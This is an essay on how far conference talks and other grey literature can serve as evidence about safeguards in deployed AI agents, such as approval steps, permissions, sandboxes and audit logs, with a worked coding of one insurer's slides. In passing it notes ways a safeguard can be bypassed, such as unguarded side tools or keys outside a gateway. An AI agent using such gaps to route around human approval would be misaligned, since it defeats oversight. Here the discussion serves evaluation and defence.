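# Practitioner talks as evidence about the safeguards in deployed AI agents

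## What practitioner sources are and what they are asked to show

An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser, a company database or a payment system, so that it can carry out a task over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, prepare insurance requests and deal with customers. Agents' actions can do damage, so builders add safeguards, such as limiting what an agent can reach, requiring a person to approve its riskier actions, or keeping a record of what it did. Outsiders studying these safeguards often have few sources besides the builders' own conference talks, engineering blogs and white papers. Software engineering researchers have methods for reviewing such material, but they disagree about how far it counts as evidence.

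Agents are in wide use, at least in large firms. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue reported scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. These figures are self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on AI, but there is little doubt that large firms are using agents more.

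The designs of deployed agents are mostly not public. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents from public material and correspondence with developers. They classed 23 as fully closed source at the product level and found that most developers publish little about safety. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted to interview the teams behind working agents, but found that companies' secrecy about their systems limited who would take part.

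A practitioner talk, as used here, is a recorded presentation by someone who builds or operates systems, usually at an industry conference. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 recorded talks and reports that the cloud company Amazon Web Services held 720 sessions on AI agents in one week at its re:Invent conference. A speaker may have spent a year on one agent and know things about it that no outsider can look up, but the speaker also chooses what to present.

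### Deployed agents and the software around them

People use the word "agent" loosely. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a handbook for product and engineering teams, counts a system as an agent if the language model decides how the work proceeds, which excludes simple chatbots and programs that only label text. Pan and colleagues reserve "deployed agents" for systems in production or in a pilot, and only 86 of their 306 survey responses concerned such a system. A deployed agent is therefore a language model that acts through tools and has real users, in production or in a pilot. The requirement of real use matters because a speaker can present a prototype in much the same way as a system that serves thousands of people.

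*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent harnesses, most of them for coding, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software around the model that runs its loop, tools, permissions and logs. In rough outline, the harness sends the model a task and a list of available tools, and the model returns text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness then runs the tool or blocks the call, adds the result to the conversation, and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches some limit. Because code in the harness, rather than the model, makes the call to an outside system such as a payment system, that code is the natural place to put a safeguard.

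Harnesses vary widely in how many safety controls their builders include. The smallest one that Barbaste and colleagues examined, mini-SWE-agent, has about a hundred lines of code, and its safety controls are limits on cost and the number of steps. At the other end, OpenAI's Codex CLI combines policy rules, a second language model that reviews requests for approval, and isolation by the operating system.

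An audience therefore learns rather little about an agent from the name of its model. On *SWE-Bench Mobile*, a set of 50 coding tasks, the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2 percent in one harness and 12 percent in another. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites this as a sixfold difference, but the comparison is crude, since it amounts to about one success against six, and the exact ratio deserves no weight. Harnesses also change faster than models do. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports a study of 35 harness releases with the model held constant. Its premise is that an update can change which tools an agent has, or when its loop stops, while the model stays the same. The harness described in a talk may have changed since the talk was given.

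One kind of safeguard is an oversight pattern, a recurring way of having people approve, review or interrupt an agent's work. The simplest example is an approval prompt before a payment. The agent fills the shopping basket, and the harness holds the purchase until the user confirms it. Staufer and colleagues found four browser agents that stop for confirmation only at high-risk steps such as logging in and paying.

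A permission pattern is a recurring way of limiting what an agent can reach or do. For example, if an agent looks up customers through a database account with read-only rights, the database will reject any attempt to change a record, whatever text the model produces. A sandbox applies the same idea more broadly by letting the agent run programs in a sealed-off computing environment, without access to the rest of the machine.

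A monitoring pattern is a recurring way of recording and checking what an agent did, such as logging the time, inputs and result of each tool call. An investigator can use such a log to find out next week which customer records the agent opened today. The log alone doesn't prevent any action, and it is of little use if nobody reads it.

### Grey literature and its shades

Librarians call the kind of material that builders produce grey literature. The standard definition dates from a 1997 conference in Luxembourg, and Schöpfel (2011) sets out its history in *Towards a Prague Definition of Grey Literature*. It covers material that government, academics, business and industry produce at all levels, in print and electronic formats, "but which is not controlled by commercial publishers". A 2004 conference in New York added that publishing is not the main activity of the body that produces the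 material. A bank that posts its engineer's talk on a video site has therefore produced grey literature, because publishing is not its main business. Scholars dispute the definition's exact boundary, but on most readings it includes conference talks, company blogs and white papers from AI firms.

The category is broad enough to include both a ministry's statistical report and an anonymous post about a weekend project. Adams, Smart and Huff (2017), in *Shades of Grey*, therefore proposed grading the material along two dimensions. Source expertise is the extent to which a reader can determine the authority of the content's producer. Outlet control is the extent to which someone produces, moderates or edits the content according to explicit and transparent criteria. Both range continuously from unknown to known.

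Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2017), in *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews*, adapted the model to software engineering, with three tiers:

| Tier | Outlet control and credibility | Typical material |
|---|---|---|
| First | High | Books, magazines, government reports, white papers |
| Second | Moderate | Presentations, videos, news articles, annual reports, question-and-answer sites, wiki articles |
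| Third | Low | Blogs, emails, tweets |

A conference talk and its recording are in the second tier, and the engineering blog post that often accompanies them is in the third. A talk ranks in the middle because the speaker's expertise is fairly well known but outlet control is weaker. If a named engineer from a named bank describes the bank's support agent, a reader can look up the engineer's job. The organisers decide who gets a slot, but this is much less scrutiny than a referee asking to see the data.

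A source's format gives only a first guess at its tier. Garousi and colleagues move a presentation down to the third tier if it is about new ideas, which would apply to many talks on how a team intends to make its agent safe. Adams and colleagues say that tweets usually belong in the bottom tier, but that tweets from a closed conference of experts might belong in the second or even the first. They advise reviewers to judge sources afresh for each project.

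For talks about agents, two limits of the model seem to me more serious than fuzzy edges.

It does not account for what the producer stands to gain, so a vendor's white paper about its own product starts in the top tier. It also grades each source as a whole, even though an engineer can be authoritative about the part of the system she built and only hopeful about a colleague's part.

Even a candid expert's report reflects their interpretation of events. *Benefitting from the Grey Literature in Software Engineering Research* (Garousi, Felderer and colleagues, 2019) describes how a practitioner experiences something, interprets it in light of earlier beliefs, reasons about it, and then reports some of the result. Readers see only that report. An engineer who saw an approval prompt appear in every test may sincerely tell an audience that it always appears.

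### Four kinds of claim in one sentence

Whether a talk is good enough evidence depends on the claim it has to support. Suppose a speaker says, "Our agent cannot issue a refund without human approval." A listener can take four different claims from that sentence.

| Kind of claim | The refund sentence, read that way |
|---|---|
| Existence: someone does this | At least one company has a person approve the refunds its agent proposes |
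| Description: this named system works so | This company's agent works that way, for every refund |
| Prevalence: this share of systems do it | Some stated share of agents that handle refunds work that way |
| Effectiveness: it reduces harm | Fewer wrong or fraudulent refunds go out than would without the approval step |

One genuine case is enough to show that a safeguard exists in a deployed agent. The speaker's word is good evidence of such a case, and a live demonstration, or a view of the queue where staff approve refunds, is better. The most likely error is that the speaker describes a plan or a prototype and the listener assumes it is a running system. Proof would therefore include some sign that real customers use the agent.

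Description is much more demanding, mostly because of the word "cannot". A builder can write "never issue a refund without approval" into the model's instructions, and the model may comply almost every time. That might justify saying that the agent "does not" issue unapproved refunds, but not that it "cannot". This distinction is central to *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026), which calls polite instruction "the weakest of controls" and does not count a system as a harness unless it has at least one control that is independent of the model's obedience.

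A stronger version appears in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the documentation for the company's agent-building toolkit. The developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the toolkit records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns the paused run in a form the developer can store. The run resumes from where it stopped after the developer's application approves or rejects the pending call, so the model's output alone cannot complete the call.

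But a company could use this mechanism and the speaker's sentence could still be false. The documentation allows approval by "a person or policy", and the sample code approves every pending call in a loop, with no person involved. That is reasonable in a demonstration but would be a flaw in a product. The speaker's "refund" may also not cover every refund. In its guide for builders, OpenAI recommends human oversight for large refunds, and only "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", so a company that follows the advice may let small refunds through and later drop the step altogether. Finally, an approval step guards only the tool to which the developer attached it. If the agent has another tool that issues store credit or edits order records directly, money can leave through that tool without approval.

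To verify the description, an examiner would want the harness code and configuration at a stated version, a list of every tool and credential the agent has, and the results of a test in which someone tried to get a refund past the approval step. Payment records would also help if they matched each refund to an earlier approval from a staff member's account. The version matters because a speaker's claim that an agent "cannot" do something might be false of one version and true of another released three months later. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight harnesses with their versions from a quarter earlier and found that builders were moving rules of behaviour out of prompt text and into configuration.

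No single speaker can show how common a safeguard is, because "our agent" is one agent. To establish prevalence, a study needs a defined population, a sample that does not depend on who volunteers to speak, and the same question about every system in the sample. The choice of population alone can change the answer. Staufer and colleagues included only products open to the public, whereas in the survey by Pan and colleagues, 52 percent of the deployed agents' users were internal employees, so a percentage from one study does not carry over to the other. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat their findings as qualitative evidence "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates".

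Even surveys with a clear question can give unstable numbers. In *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, Plumb (2026) reported two waves of a survey by the trade publication VentureBeat. In July, 75 percent of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said that they already allow some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or are preparing to do so within a year. In August, 56 percent said so. A fifth of these companies are unlikely to have rebuilt their release process in a month. The question combines present practice with plans, so the total can fall when managers change their plans, even if no system changes. The drop could also come from differences between the respondents in the two waves.

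To show that the approval step is effective, the company would have to compare the number of wrong refunds with and without it, over similar periods or for customers assigned at random. Someone other than the approving staff would have to judge which refunds were wrong. A speaker who reports only how many refunds staff rejected hasn't shown that the step is effective, because careful and random review can produce the same number. For example, an agent might propose 1,000 refunds in a month, 50 of them wrong, and staff might reject 20. If all 20 are wrong, the approval step has prevented 40 percent of the errors. If staff are clicking more or less at random, they will catch about one wrong refund and turn away 19 customers who were owed money.

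## The case for reviewing practitioner sources systematically

One talk can show that a safeguard exists, and perhaps how it works in one company. Some software engineering researchers try to learn more from such sources by collecting many of them under fixed rules. In a systematic literature review, the reviewers write down in advance how they will search, what they will include and how they will judge it, so that others can check the work. A multivocal review is a systematic review that includes grey literature as well as academic papers. The term comes from education research of the early 1990s. Its main advocates in software engineering are Vahid Garousi, Michael Felderer and Mika Mäntylä.

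### Why papers alone may not be enough

Most people who build software never publish in an academic venue. In their 2019 chapter on grey literature, Garousi and colleagues compared about 23 million software developers worldwide with some 4,000 researchers who actively publish in the field's major journals, or one researcher for every 5,750 developers. The 4,000 is a lower bound, but even ten times as many researchers would be a tiny minority.

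Papers can also lag behind practice. In *The need for multivocal literature reviews in software engineering*, Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2016) searched the web for what three reviews of only academic sources had left out. One review, on testing graphical interfaces, had missed many commercial tools and the difficulties that testers report when using them. Researchers who don't know those difficulties are likely to solve problems that industry doesn't have. The delay matters more for AI agents, because a paper may describe a harness that its builders have since replaced.

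The best argument in Garousi and colleagues' guidelines for multivocal reviews is that researchers apply a double standard, having long accepted interviews with practitioners as academic evidence while ignoring what the same people write themselves. For example, a bank engineer's description of the queue where staff approve refunds becomes data if a researcher gets it in an interview, but most reviewers leave it out if the engineer gives it in a talk.

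This complaint is fair, but a talk still isn't as good as an interview. An interviewer can ask whether the queue covers every refund, and can promise anonymity, which makes it easier for the engineer to admit that it doesn't. Proposals of this kind prompted Kitchenham, Madeyski and Budgen to investigate, in *How Should Software Engineering Secondary Studies Include Grey Material?*, whether the guidelines for systematic reviews need to change to accommodate grey literature.

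Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä do not think every review should include grey literature. They expect it to add little on the mathematics of formal methods, which few practitioners write about. They also found little to gain from it on technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code create later, perhaps because 57 percent of the sources in the latest academic review came from venues where industry was already active.

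### The test-automation review

Garousi and Mäntylä (2016), in *When and what to automate in software testing?*, reviewed advice on a decision most software teams face. A tester can check a program by hand or write a second program that runs the check automatically. The automatic check takes more work to set up and is worthwhile only if it runs often enough. They searched Google Scholar for papers and ordinary Google for everything else. They started with 93 candidates and kept 78, of which 52 were grey literature: 46 online articles and white papers, four cost calculators and two YouTube videos.

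Garousi and colleagues drew 15 factors that bear on the decision from these sources. The most common were the need to repeat old tests after each change (44 sources), costs and benefits (43), and how stable the software is (39). Grey literature accounted for 219 mentions of the factors and academic sources for 67. There were twice as many grey sources, but they also mentioned more factors each, about 4.2 against 2.6. Two factors, the team's development process and whether there is a reliable way to tell a right test result from a wrong one, appeared only in grey sources. These two factors are better evidence for including grey literature than the totals are, because even a careful review of the academic sources alone would have missed them.

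The grey sources had much weaker evidence for their claims. Only 13 of the 52 examined any software system, compared with 15 of the 26 formal sources. A Microsoft engineer's blog post, for example, repeated another tester's estimate that an automated test must run 15 to 17 times to break even. Two sources in the pool that studied real systems reported 13 and 22 runs, so the estimate is plausible, but a reader of the post had no way to tell. Garousi and Mäntylä concede that some practitioners may only have repeated what they had heard: "We do not know, how we know, what we know."

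They also warn that the number of mentions does not measure a factor's importance. Their review provides a good list of considerations, which they turned into a checklist for test managers but had not yet validated. A similar review of talks on agents could produce a good list of safeguards. But if 44 speakers recommended approval prompts, that would show only that the advice is popular.

### What nine reviews would have lost

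Test automation might be an unusually favourable topic. *What Evidence We Would Miss If We Do Not Use Grey Literature?* (Kamei, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) therefore searched for every multivocal review from 2017 to 2019 that followed the Garousi guidelines, and nine of 60 candidates qualified. For each review, it traced which findings rested on grey sources and which on papers.

Grey literature contributed much more to some reviews than to others. In a review of how developers structure Android apps, 38 of 42 guidelines came from grey sources. A review of DevOps, the practice of combining software development with day-to-day operation, listed 24 types of risk, nine of them found only in grey sources and eight only in papers. A review of what makes a good code change had no theme that came from grey literature alone. Grey sources also added nothing different to a review of why software research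 lacks practical relevance, but academics had written all of those sources. Grey literature seems to help most when its writers know something that paper authors don't.

Kamei and colleagues classified 384 grey sources by producer. Practitioners wrote 130, consultants or companies 87, and tool vendors 86. (Their counts for the nine reviews add up to 521, so the classification probably leaves some sources out.) The sources contributed mostly explanations and recommendations, and very little that was empirical. Vendors alone produced more than a fifth of the classified sources, which should worry anyone planning a similar review of agent safeguards, because many speakers on that subject are selling a product.

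The study has two limitations. All nine review teams had already decided that grey literature was worth including, so the topics were favourable. Kamei and colleagues also measured how much the reviewers used the material, not whether it was right. The 38 Android guidelines may be knowledge that academics lack, or habits that nobody has tested. *Grey literature in software engineering* (Kamei, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) looks at ten years of research that used grey literature and also credits it with practical perspectives that are scarce in papers.

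### Deciding, searching and stopping

The first step is to decide whether to include grey literature. Garousi and colleagues offer seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether papers alone are insufficient to settle the subject, whether context matters, and whether practitioners have written a lot about it. A single yes suggests including grey literature. They admit that almost every topic in software engineering gets a yes on context, so in practice the test rules out very few topics.

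For agent safeguards, it would be more useful to ask separately, for each kind of claim, whether a review needs talks. A reviewer who wants to know which safeguards exist or what they consist of needs talks, because other public accounts are lacking. A reviewer who wants to know whether approval steps reduce harm should look first for experiments, and could reasonably leave talks out.

Garousi and colleagues suggest four ways to search: general search engines, specialised sites, links to and from sources already found, and writing to people directly. They also recommend an informal search beforehand to learn the words that practitioners use. An academic might type "human oversight" or "access control". The Agentic AI Foundation's *56 things we learned from MCP Dev Summit Bengaluru* is a digest of talks on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. Its speakers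 talk about gateways, scoped tokens, session isolation, audit trails and "failing closed". A first search string for agent safeguards might therefore be:

`("AI agent" OR "LLM agent" OR MCP) AND ("human in the loop" OR approval OR guardrail OR gateway OR sandbox OR "scoped token" OR "audit trail") AND ("in production" OR pilot) AND (talk OR slides OR transcript)`

Garousi and Mäntylä used four short search strings, and a reviewer would probably have to split this one up as well. It is also biased towards success stories, since speakers use "in production" when they are pleased with a launch. It could easily miss the Bengaluru talk in which Shannon Williams of Obot AI described people who discovered an MCP connection in their own systems "because of a breach". A second search should replace "in production" with words such as "incident", "breach", "rollback" and "postmortem".

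Deciding when to stop searching is harder for web sources than for papers, because a web search has no natural end. One search string in the test-automation review returned 1,330,000 hits. The reviewers read the first ten pages of results and continued only if the tenth still looked relevant. In the guidelines, Garousi and colleagues list three possible stopping rules. Reviewers can stop when new sources add no new ideas, when they have read a fixed number of hits, or when they have covered all the evidence.

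The first rule is enough for listing the kinds of safeguard in use, because once twenty further talks have added no new kind, the twenty-first is unlikely to add one. It is unsuitable for estimating how common each kind is, because the talks a reviewer sees depend on the search engine. A reviewer who wants a percentage needs to code every talk in a closed set, such as all the sessions on agents at five named conferences in one year. Even then, the result is the share of talks that mention a safeguard, which may be far from the share of agents that use it.

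### Choosing sources and scoring them

In the test-automation review, both reviewers searched independently and then voted on which sources to keep. A source had to help with deciding when or what to automate. A rule for agent safeguards needs more conditions. It might include a source if the speaker describes at least one safeguard in a particular agent, the agent has real users, and a recording, transcript or slides are available to inspect.

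Two talks show how such a rule would apply. In a QCon AI talk, the software architect Tracy Bannon offers a framework for "Minimum Viable Governance" of agents. The talk is advice and stays out unless the transcript also describes a particular live agent. *How Airbnb guardrailed its AI customer support agent* (QCon San Francisco, 2026) is a harder case. According to its abstract, the talk gives a blueprint for layered guardrails. Airbnb is a named company with real customers, and a committee of working engineers selects the conference's sessions. But the page lists both slides and video as unavailable, so reviewers could code only what the abstract says the talk will cover. The sensible course is to write to the speaker and keep the talk out of the pool until they reply.

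Sources that pass then go through a quality checklist. Garousi and colleagues ask twenty questions under eight criteria. Each question is worth one point, or half a point if the answer is "partly". The last column below adapts the questions to talks about agents.

| Criterion | Points | What to check in an agent talk |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 4 | Did the speaker build or run the agent? Does the employer operate it? |
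| Method | 6 | Does the speaker name the agent, state limits and explain where the figures come from? |
| Objectivity | 4 | Does the speaker report failures? Do the data support the conclusion? Who gains? |
| Date | 1 | When was the talk, and which version of the harness does it concern? |
| Position among related sources | 1 | Does the speaker link to documentation, code or incident reports? |
| Novelty | 2 | Does the talk add a safeguard, or support or contradict an earlier account? |
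| Impact | 1 | How many views, citations and links does it have? |
| Outlet | 1 | White paper 1, presentation 0.5, blog post 0 |

The checklist's weakness is its scoring. Freedom from vested interest is worth one point in twenty, the same as popularity, so a vendor's well-known engineer can lose that point and still score 19. To demonstrate the checklist, Garousi and colleagues scored five sources from the test-automation review. The totals ranged from 12 to 19, so all five would pass their suggested threshold of 10. All five also got the full point for freedom from vested interest, including a consulting firm's white paper on what to automate. The demonstration also placed presentations in the lowest tier, with blog posts, although the checklist places them in the middle tier.

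They acknowledge that the guidelines still need empirical evaluation and that they knew of no multivocal review in software engineering that had used so full a checklist. De Angelis and Lonetti (2021), in *About the Assessment of Grey Literature in Software Engineering*, note that many consider assessing grey literature challenging and critical. When assessing talks about agents, a reviewer would do better to leave vested interest out of the total score and report it beside every finding.

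### Extracting and combining

The reviewers next copy what they need from each source into a form. Garousi and colleagues insist on traceability, meaning that every entry carries the words it rests on and their place in the source. They learned this from past reviews, in which colleagues could not find where an entry had come from. For a talk, the coder would record the quotation and the minute. A form for agent safeguards might have these fields:

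| Field | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Speaker's role | Job title, and whether the speaker built, runs, sells or advises on the agent |
| Employer | Name and main business |
| Commercial interest | Whether the employer sells the tool described, and whether the event's host or sponsor does |
| Agent and users | What the agent does, and for whom |
| Safeguard | The speaker's words, with the minute or slide; oversight, permission or monitoring |
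| Status | Live, pilot, planned, optional or unclear |
| Proof shown | None, diagram, demonstration, logs, test results or code |

"Optional" describes a safeguard that customers or staff can switch off. A vendor may truthfully tell an audience that its product has an approval step even if most of its customers have disabled it.

The field for commercial interest has to cover the host as well as the employer. The interest is plain in *Production AI agents* (Freitas, 2026), in which a vice president of PagerDuty talks about deploying agents in a session that PagerDuty sponsored. It is less obvious when Toyota engineers report more than fifty agents in production, because Toyota makes cars. But according to 8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype* (2026), they spoke at a conference of the software company LangChain and presented its product, LangSmith, as their monitoring board. A host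 has little reason to invite a customer who found its product useless. Datadog sells monitoring, and the abstract of its talk *Deterministic until proven otherwise*, given at its own event, argues that agents need a new approach to monitoring.

Summaries leave much of the form empty. For each session, the Agentic AI Foundation names the speaker and usually an employer, and gives one point and one quotation. For a session by Hariskumar Panakkal of Wipro, the point is that banking patterns "can" keep personal data away from the model. A coder can't tell from that whether any bank does so, and would have to watch the recording to fill in the fields for status and proof.

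Combining the entries mostly means grouping them. Garousi and Mäntylä began with four categories they expected to find, found these too narrow, and built the rest from the sources. A reviewer of agent talks could begin with oversight, permission and monitoring patterns but would soon have to adjust them, since a gateway may both block requests and log them. Statistical pooling is not feasible. Garousi and colleagues have seen virtually no controlled experiments in grey literature, and its surveys often omit the standard deviations that pooling needs.

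The reviewer also has to count people rather than documents. In the recording *Designing AI Platforms for Reliability*, Erickson explains how NVIDIA designs and tests its agents, and InfoQ's *QConAI NY 2025* (2025) is a news story about a talk he gave under the same title. Both sources are one engineer's testimony. Animesh Pathak of the company Harness appeared in three sessions at the Bengaluru conference. If all three recommended the same safeguard, counting sessions would wrongly suggest three independent supporters. Such repetition is easy to overlook in material like the 138 agent talks that Su and colleagues reviewed.

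### One talk, coded

Bowtie (2026), an online insurer in Hong Kong, published slides from a talk at the AgentCon conference about how its staff work with AI agents. Three engineers started having AI write their code full-time, and six months later more than 50 people were doing so. This report's coding uses the slides on access keys, adoption and the company's layers of control.

The employer sells insurance and not the tools it describes, which makes it a better witness than most. It still has a reputation to look after, and the deck includes a slide about the company. The speaker is an insider ("Our lesson at Bowtie"). A coder would take the job title, and the names of any sponsors, from the conference programme. The agents' users are the company's own staff. The slide on layers gives four entries for the rest of the form:

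| Safeguard | Kind | Status | Proof on the slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway as the "single choke point" for requests to language models, with checks for leaking data and a view of costs | Permission and monitoring | Live, by implication | None |
| MCP servers that require a login and offer "scoped, auditable tools" | Permission and monitoring | Live, by implication | None |
| Custom skills, which write team standards into prompts | Instruction only | Live, by implication | None |
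| The same governance for autonomous agents, with "no human at the keyboard" | Unclear | Planned | None |

The first three entries are probably in use, but Bowtie only implies this by describing just the autonomous agents as work in progress. The coder should record that their status was implied. The third entry barely counts as a safeguard, since it consists only of instructions to the model.

The wording needs the same care. "Auditable" means that someone could check what the tools did, which doesn't establish that anyone monitors them. "Single choke point" would be false if even one working key reached a model by another route. On another slide, Bowtie warns that a key shared by a team still works after a member leaves. An examiner would ask for a list of every key that is valid outside the gateway. The slides also describe the headcount inconsistently. One has "50+" people "including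 non-engineers", and the heading of another has "50+ engineers". The difference is minor, but a coder who paraphrased would have lost it.

These slides score as follows on the quality checklist. The half points are judgement calls, and a second coder might well score some of them differently.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 1 to 3 of 4 | The speaker works for an established insurer, but the slides are on a GitHub page; expertise and other publications need looking up |
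| Method | 3.5 of 6 | Clear aim, question and case; no method or references; "work in progress" is the only stated limit |
| Objectivity | 1.5 of 4 | Some problems admitted, much opinion, a mild interest; the growth figures concern adoption and not safety |
| Date | 1 of 1 | 2026 |
| Position among related sources | 0 of 1 | No links to related work |
| Novelty | 2 of 2 | An insurer's own arrangement, which supports other accounts of gateways |
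| Impact | 0 to 1 of 1 | Views and links need looking up |
| Outlet | 0 to 0.5 of 1 | Depends on which of the two rankings of presentations the reviewer follows |

The total is between 9 and 12.5 out of 20, and the suggested threshold is 10. Whether the talk enters the review therefore depends on the speaker's credentials, the popularity of the page and a discrepancy in the guidelines, none of which is relevant to whether requests can bypass the gateway. The slides are reasonable evidence, at either end of that range, that at least one insurer runs its staff's agents through a gateway, but they would be poor evidence that no requests bypass it, even with a score of 20.

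## Two objections: talks are not studies, and systems can be examined directly

Bowtie's slides don't report a study, so by Kitchenham and colleagues' reasoning they would stay out of a systematic review even with a score of 20. Barbara Kitchenham co-wrote the guidelines that many software engineering reviews follow and that multivocal reviews set out to extend. A second, more practical objection is that an agent's code and logs would be better evidence than anything a speaker says about the agent.

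### A review needs studies

A systematic review combines the results of primary studies. A primary study reports original research and states its question, method, results and limits in enough detail for a reviewer to judge its rigour. Kitchenham and colleagues accept such reports wherever they appear, so a doctoral thesis or a company's technical report qualifies if the research is sound. Reviewers have good reason to look for this grey literature, because studies that found nothing new are hard to publish in journals. Kitchenham and colleagues cite a count in which 126 of 446 software engineering reviews used some grey literature.

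Talks and blog posts rarely contain a primary study. An engineer who tells an audience that her agent cannot issue a refund without approval hasn't posed a research question or explained how she checked. Kitchenham and colleagues counted only six sources in the test-automation review that reported empirical evidence, and all six were formal publications. Some of the grey sources examined a software system, so Kitchenham and colleagues evidently required more than that. Their stricter test seems right if the question is whether a method works.

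They insist on research because confident experts have been wrong before. Paediatricians once thought it obvious that premature babies needed oxygen-rich air, which blinded many of the babies. In software engineering, Boehm and Basili claimed in 2001 that reviewers who read a document from an assigned perspective catch 35 percent more defects than reviewers without directions. A 2009 analysis of the experiments found no clear advantage, and the positive results tended to come from studies that involved the original investigator or reused the original material.

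These were all mistakes about effects. A speaker who says that an approval step prevents fraud could be wrong in the same way, and so could forty speakers who agree. But a speaker can more easily check whether her company has an approval step. The examples are therefore a strong argument against using talks to show that a safeguard works, but a much weaker one against using them to show that it exists.

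Kitchenham and colleagues also argue that reviews don't need blogs to represent practitioners, because field studies in companies can do that. Budgen and others looked at 48 data sets behind software engineering reviews. They were confident that 23 rested mainly on industry studies, and thought that another 18 almost certainly included some. This argument is weaker for AI agents, because secrecy makes many companies reluctant to take part in field research.

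### The Prague definition

The two sides also mean different things by "grey literature". Kitchenham and colleagues use the Prague definition, which Schöpfel proposed after surveying 108 people, mostly information specialists. More than 60 percent of them found the definition then in use useful, but only 11 percent thought it needed no revision. Schöpfel's main worry was that this earlier definition had become too broad, since almost anything on the web comes from a body whose main business isn't publishing.

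The Prague definition keeps the old wording and adds four conditions. The material must be a document, be protected by intellectual property law, and meet a minimum level of quality, for example through peer review or other validation. It must also be worth keeping, or in Schöpfel's words "of sufficient quality to be collected and preserved" by libraries or institutional repositories.

Kitchenham and colleagues conclude that blogs, tweets, wikis, question-and-answer sites and online videos are "social media posts", not grey literature. Under this classification, a conference talk on a video site is a social media post, while a white paper by the same engineer is grey literature.

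Schöpfel's proposal explicitly rejects defining grey literature by type of document, partly because a document can be grey at one time and formally published at another, and it leaves the status of blogs open. If a university library archived a recording because researchers would want it, the recording could arguably meet all four conditions. Kitchenham and colleagues say that blogs are not "usually" collected and preserved, which is true but only describes what libraries do at present. Other researchers read the older definition more broadly. De Angelis and Lonetti, for instance, take it to cover both blogs and video.

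Whether a source meets the Prague definition matters less than whether it reports a primary study. A vendor's white paper may meet the definition, but reviewers may still exclude it because it reports no research. Kitchenham and colleagues would admit a post that describes a well-conducted study not formally published elsewhere, as long as the reviewers make sure the post remains available. If a bank ran a proper trial of its approval step and reported it only in a talk, the talk could qualify.

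Their demand that sources stay available is better supported. Readers of a review should be able to open every source and trace each finding back to it. The test-automation review cited 46 online articles and white papers by web address. When Kitchenham and Madeyski checked the addresses in May 2021, about five years after publication, only 19 still worked. They recovered 15 of the missing 27, nearly all from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Readers could no longer check the other 12, about a quarter of the 46.

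Talks on agents are likely to have the same problem. A company may withdraw a recording when the product changes, and the page for Airbnb's talk on its support agent already lists no slides or video. Kitchenham and colleagues concede that reviewers can overcome the problem for themselves by archiving each source as they extract data, though copyright may stop them from sharing the copies. In a later lecture, *Systematic Review Variants*, however, Kitchenham, Budgen and colleagues state that the Wayback Machine does not solve the problem.

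### Talks as interview material

Kitchenham and colleagues want researchers to study practitioners' posts as raw material. They argue that extracting answers to one's own questions from a blog is much like analysing an unstructured interview. A study of forty talks would then be a qualitative primary study with forty informants, and the researchers should follow the methods for such studies and call it a survey. For a study of blogs about DevOps, Kitchenham and colleagues suggest the title "Risk and Benefits of DevOps: A Survey of Blogs".

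The survey can then contribute to a mixed-methods review, in which researchers summarize the numerical findings and the qualitative findings separately and compare the two summaries. The comparison has four possible outcomes.

| Result of the comparison | What Kitchenham and colleagues advise |
|---|---|
| Studies and posts agree | Have some confidence in the finding |
| Studies and posts conflict | Prefer the studies, and look for differences in context that might explain the conflict |
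| Only posts cover the topic | Treat it as a potentially important subject for research |
| Only studies cover the topic | Consider that it may matter little to industry |

The last piece of advice is risky to apply to safeguards. If experiments show that staff approve agents' requests without reading them, and no speaker mentions it, the problem may be irrelevant to industry, or speakers may prefer not to discuss it in public.

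This proposal also treats auditing oddly. Readers of an interview study do not expect to see the transcripts, so Kitchenham and colleagues do not require a survey of blogs to let readers trace each finding to its source. A talk that has disappeared is therefore a serious defect in a review but an acceptable one in a survey, although readers cannot check it in either case. Recordings of talks are easier to share than interviews, since informants often speak on condition of anonymity. The 2019 chapter by Garousi and colleagues, drawing on Rainer and Williams's *Using blog–like documents to investigate software practice* (2019), lists public access to the original data as an advantage of such material. Researchers should save every recording and transcript they are allowed to, whatever they call the study.

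### Judging the reasoning in a source

Garousi and colleagues define grey literature in software engineering as any material "that is not formally peer-reviewed nor formally published". Talks, tweets and white papers all meet this definition, so the reviewer has to sort the good sources from the bad. Austen Rainer, one of those colleagues, has worked on that problem for several years.

Rainer looks at what a practitioner offers in support of a claim. In a 2017 paper, he modelled how the arguments in a single blog post, "The Language Wars" by the software developer Joel Spolsky, drew on Spolsky's professional experience. He then related the arguments and the experience to earlier research. According to *Towards a corpus for credibility assessment in software practitioner blog articles* (2021), Rainer and his co-author Ashley Williams have also argued that the medium alone can't determine a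 source's quality. This conflicts with any scheme that ranks every blog post below every presentation.

Researchers disagree about how much support a blog post needs. *Practitioner-generated blog posts as evidence for software engineering research* (Rainer and Williams, 2021) analysed a survey of 44 researchers, recruited mainly from the programme committees of two conferences on empirical software engineering. The most common rating for the general credibility of blog posts was a middling 3. One respondent, who gave a zero, wrote that if researchers trusted blogs "we might as well stop doing scientific research". Forty percent of respondents rated reasoning extremely important, more than for any other criterion, and 32 percent gave empirical data the same rating.

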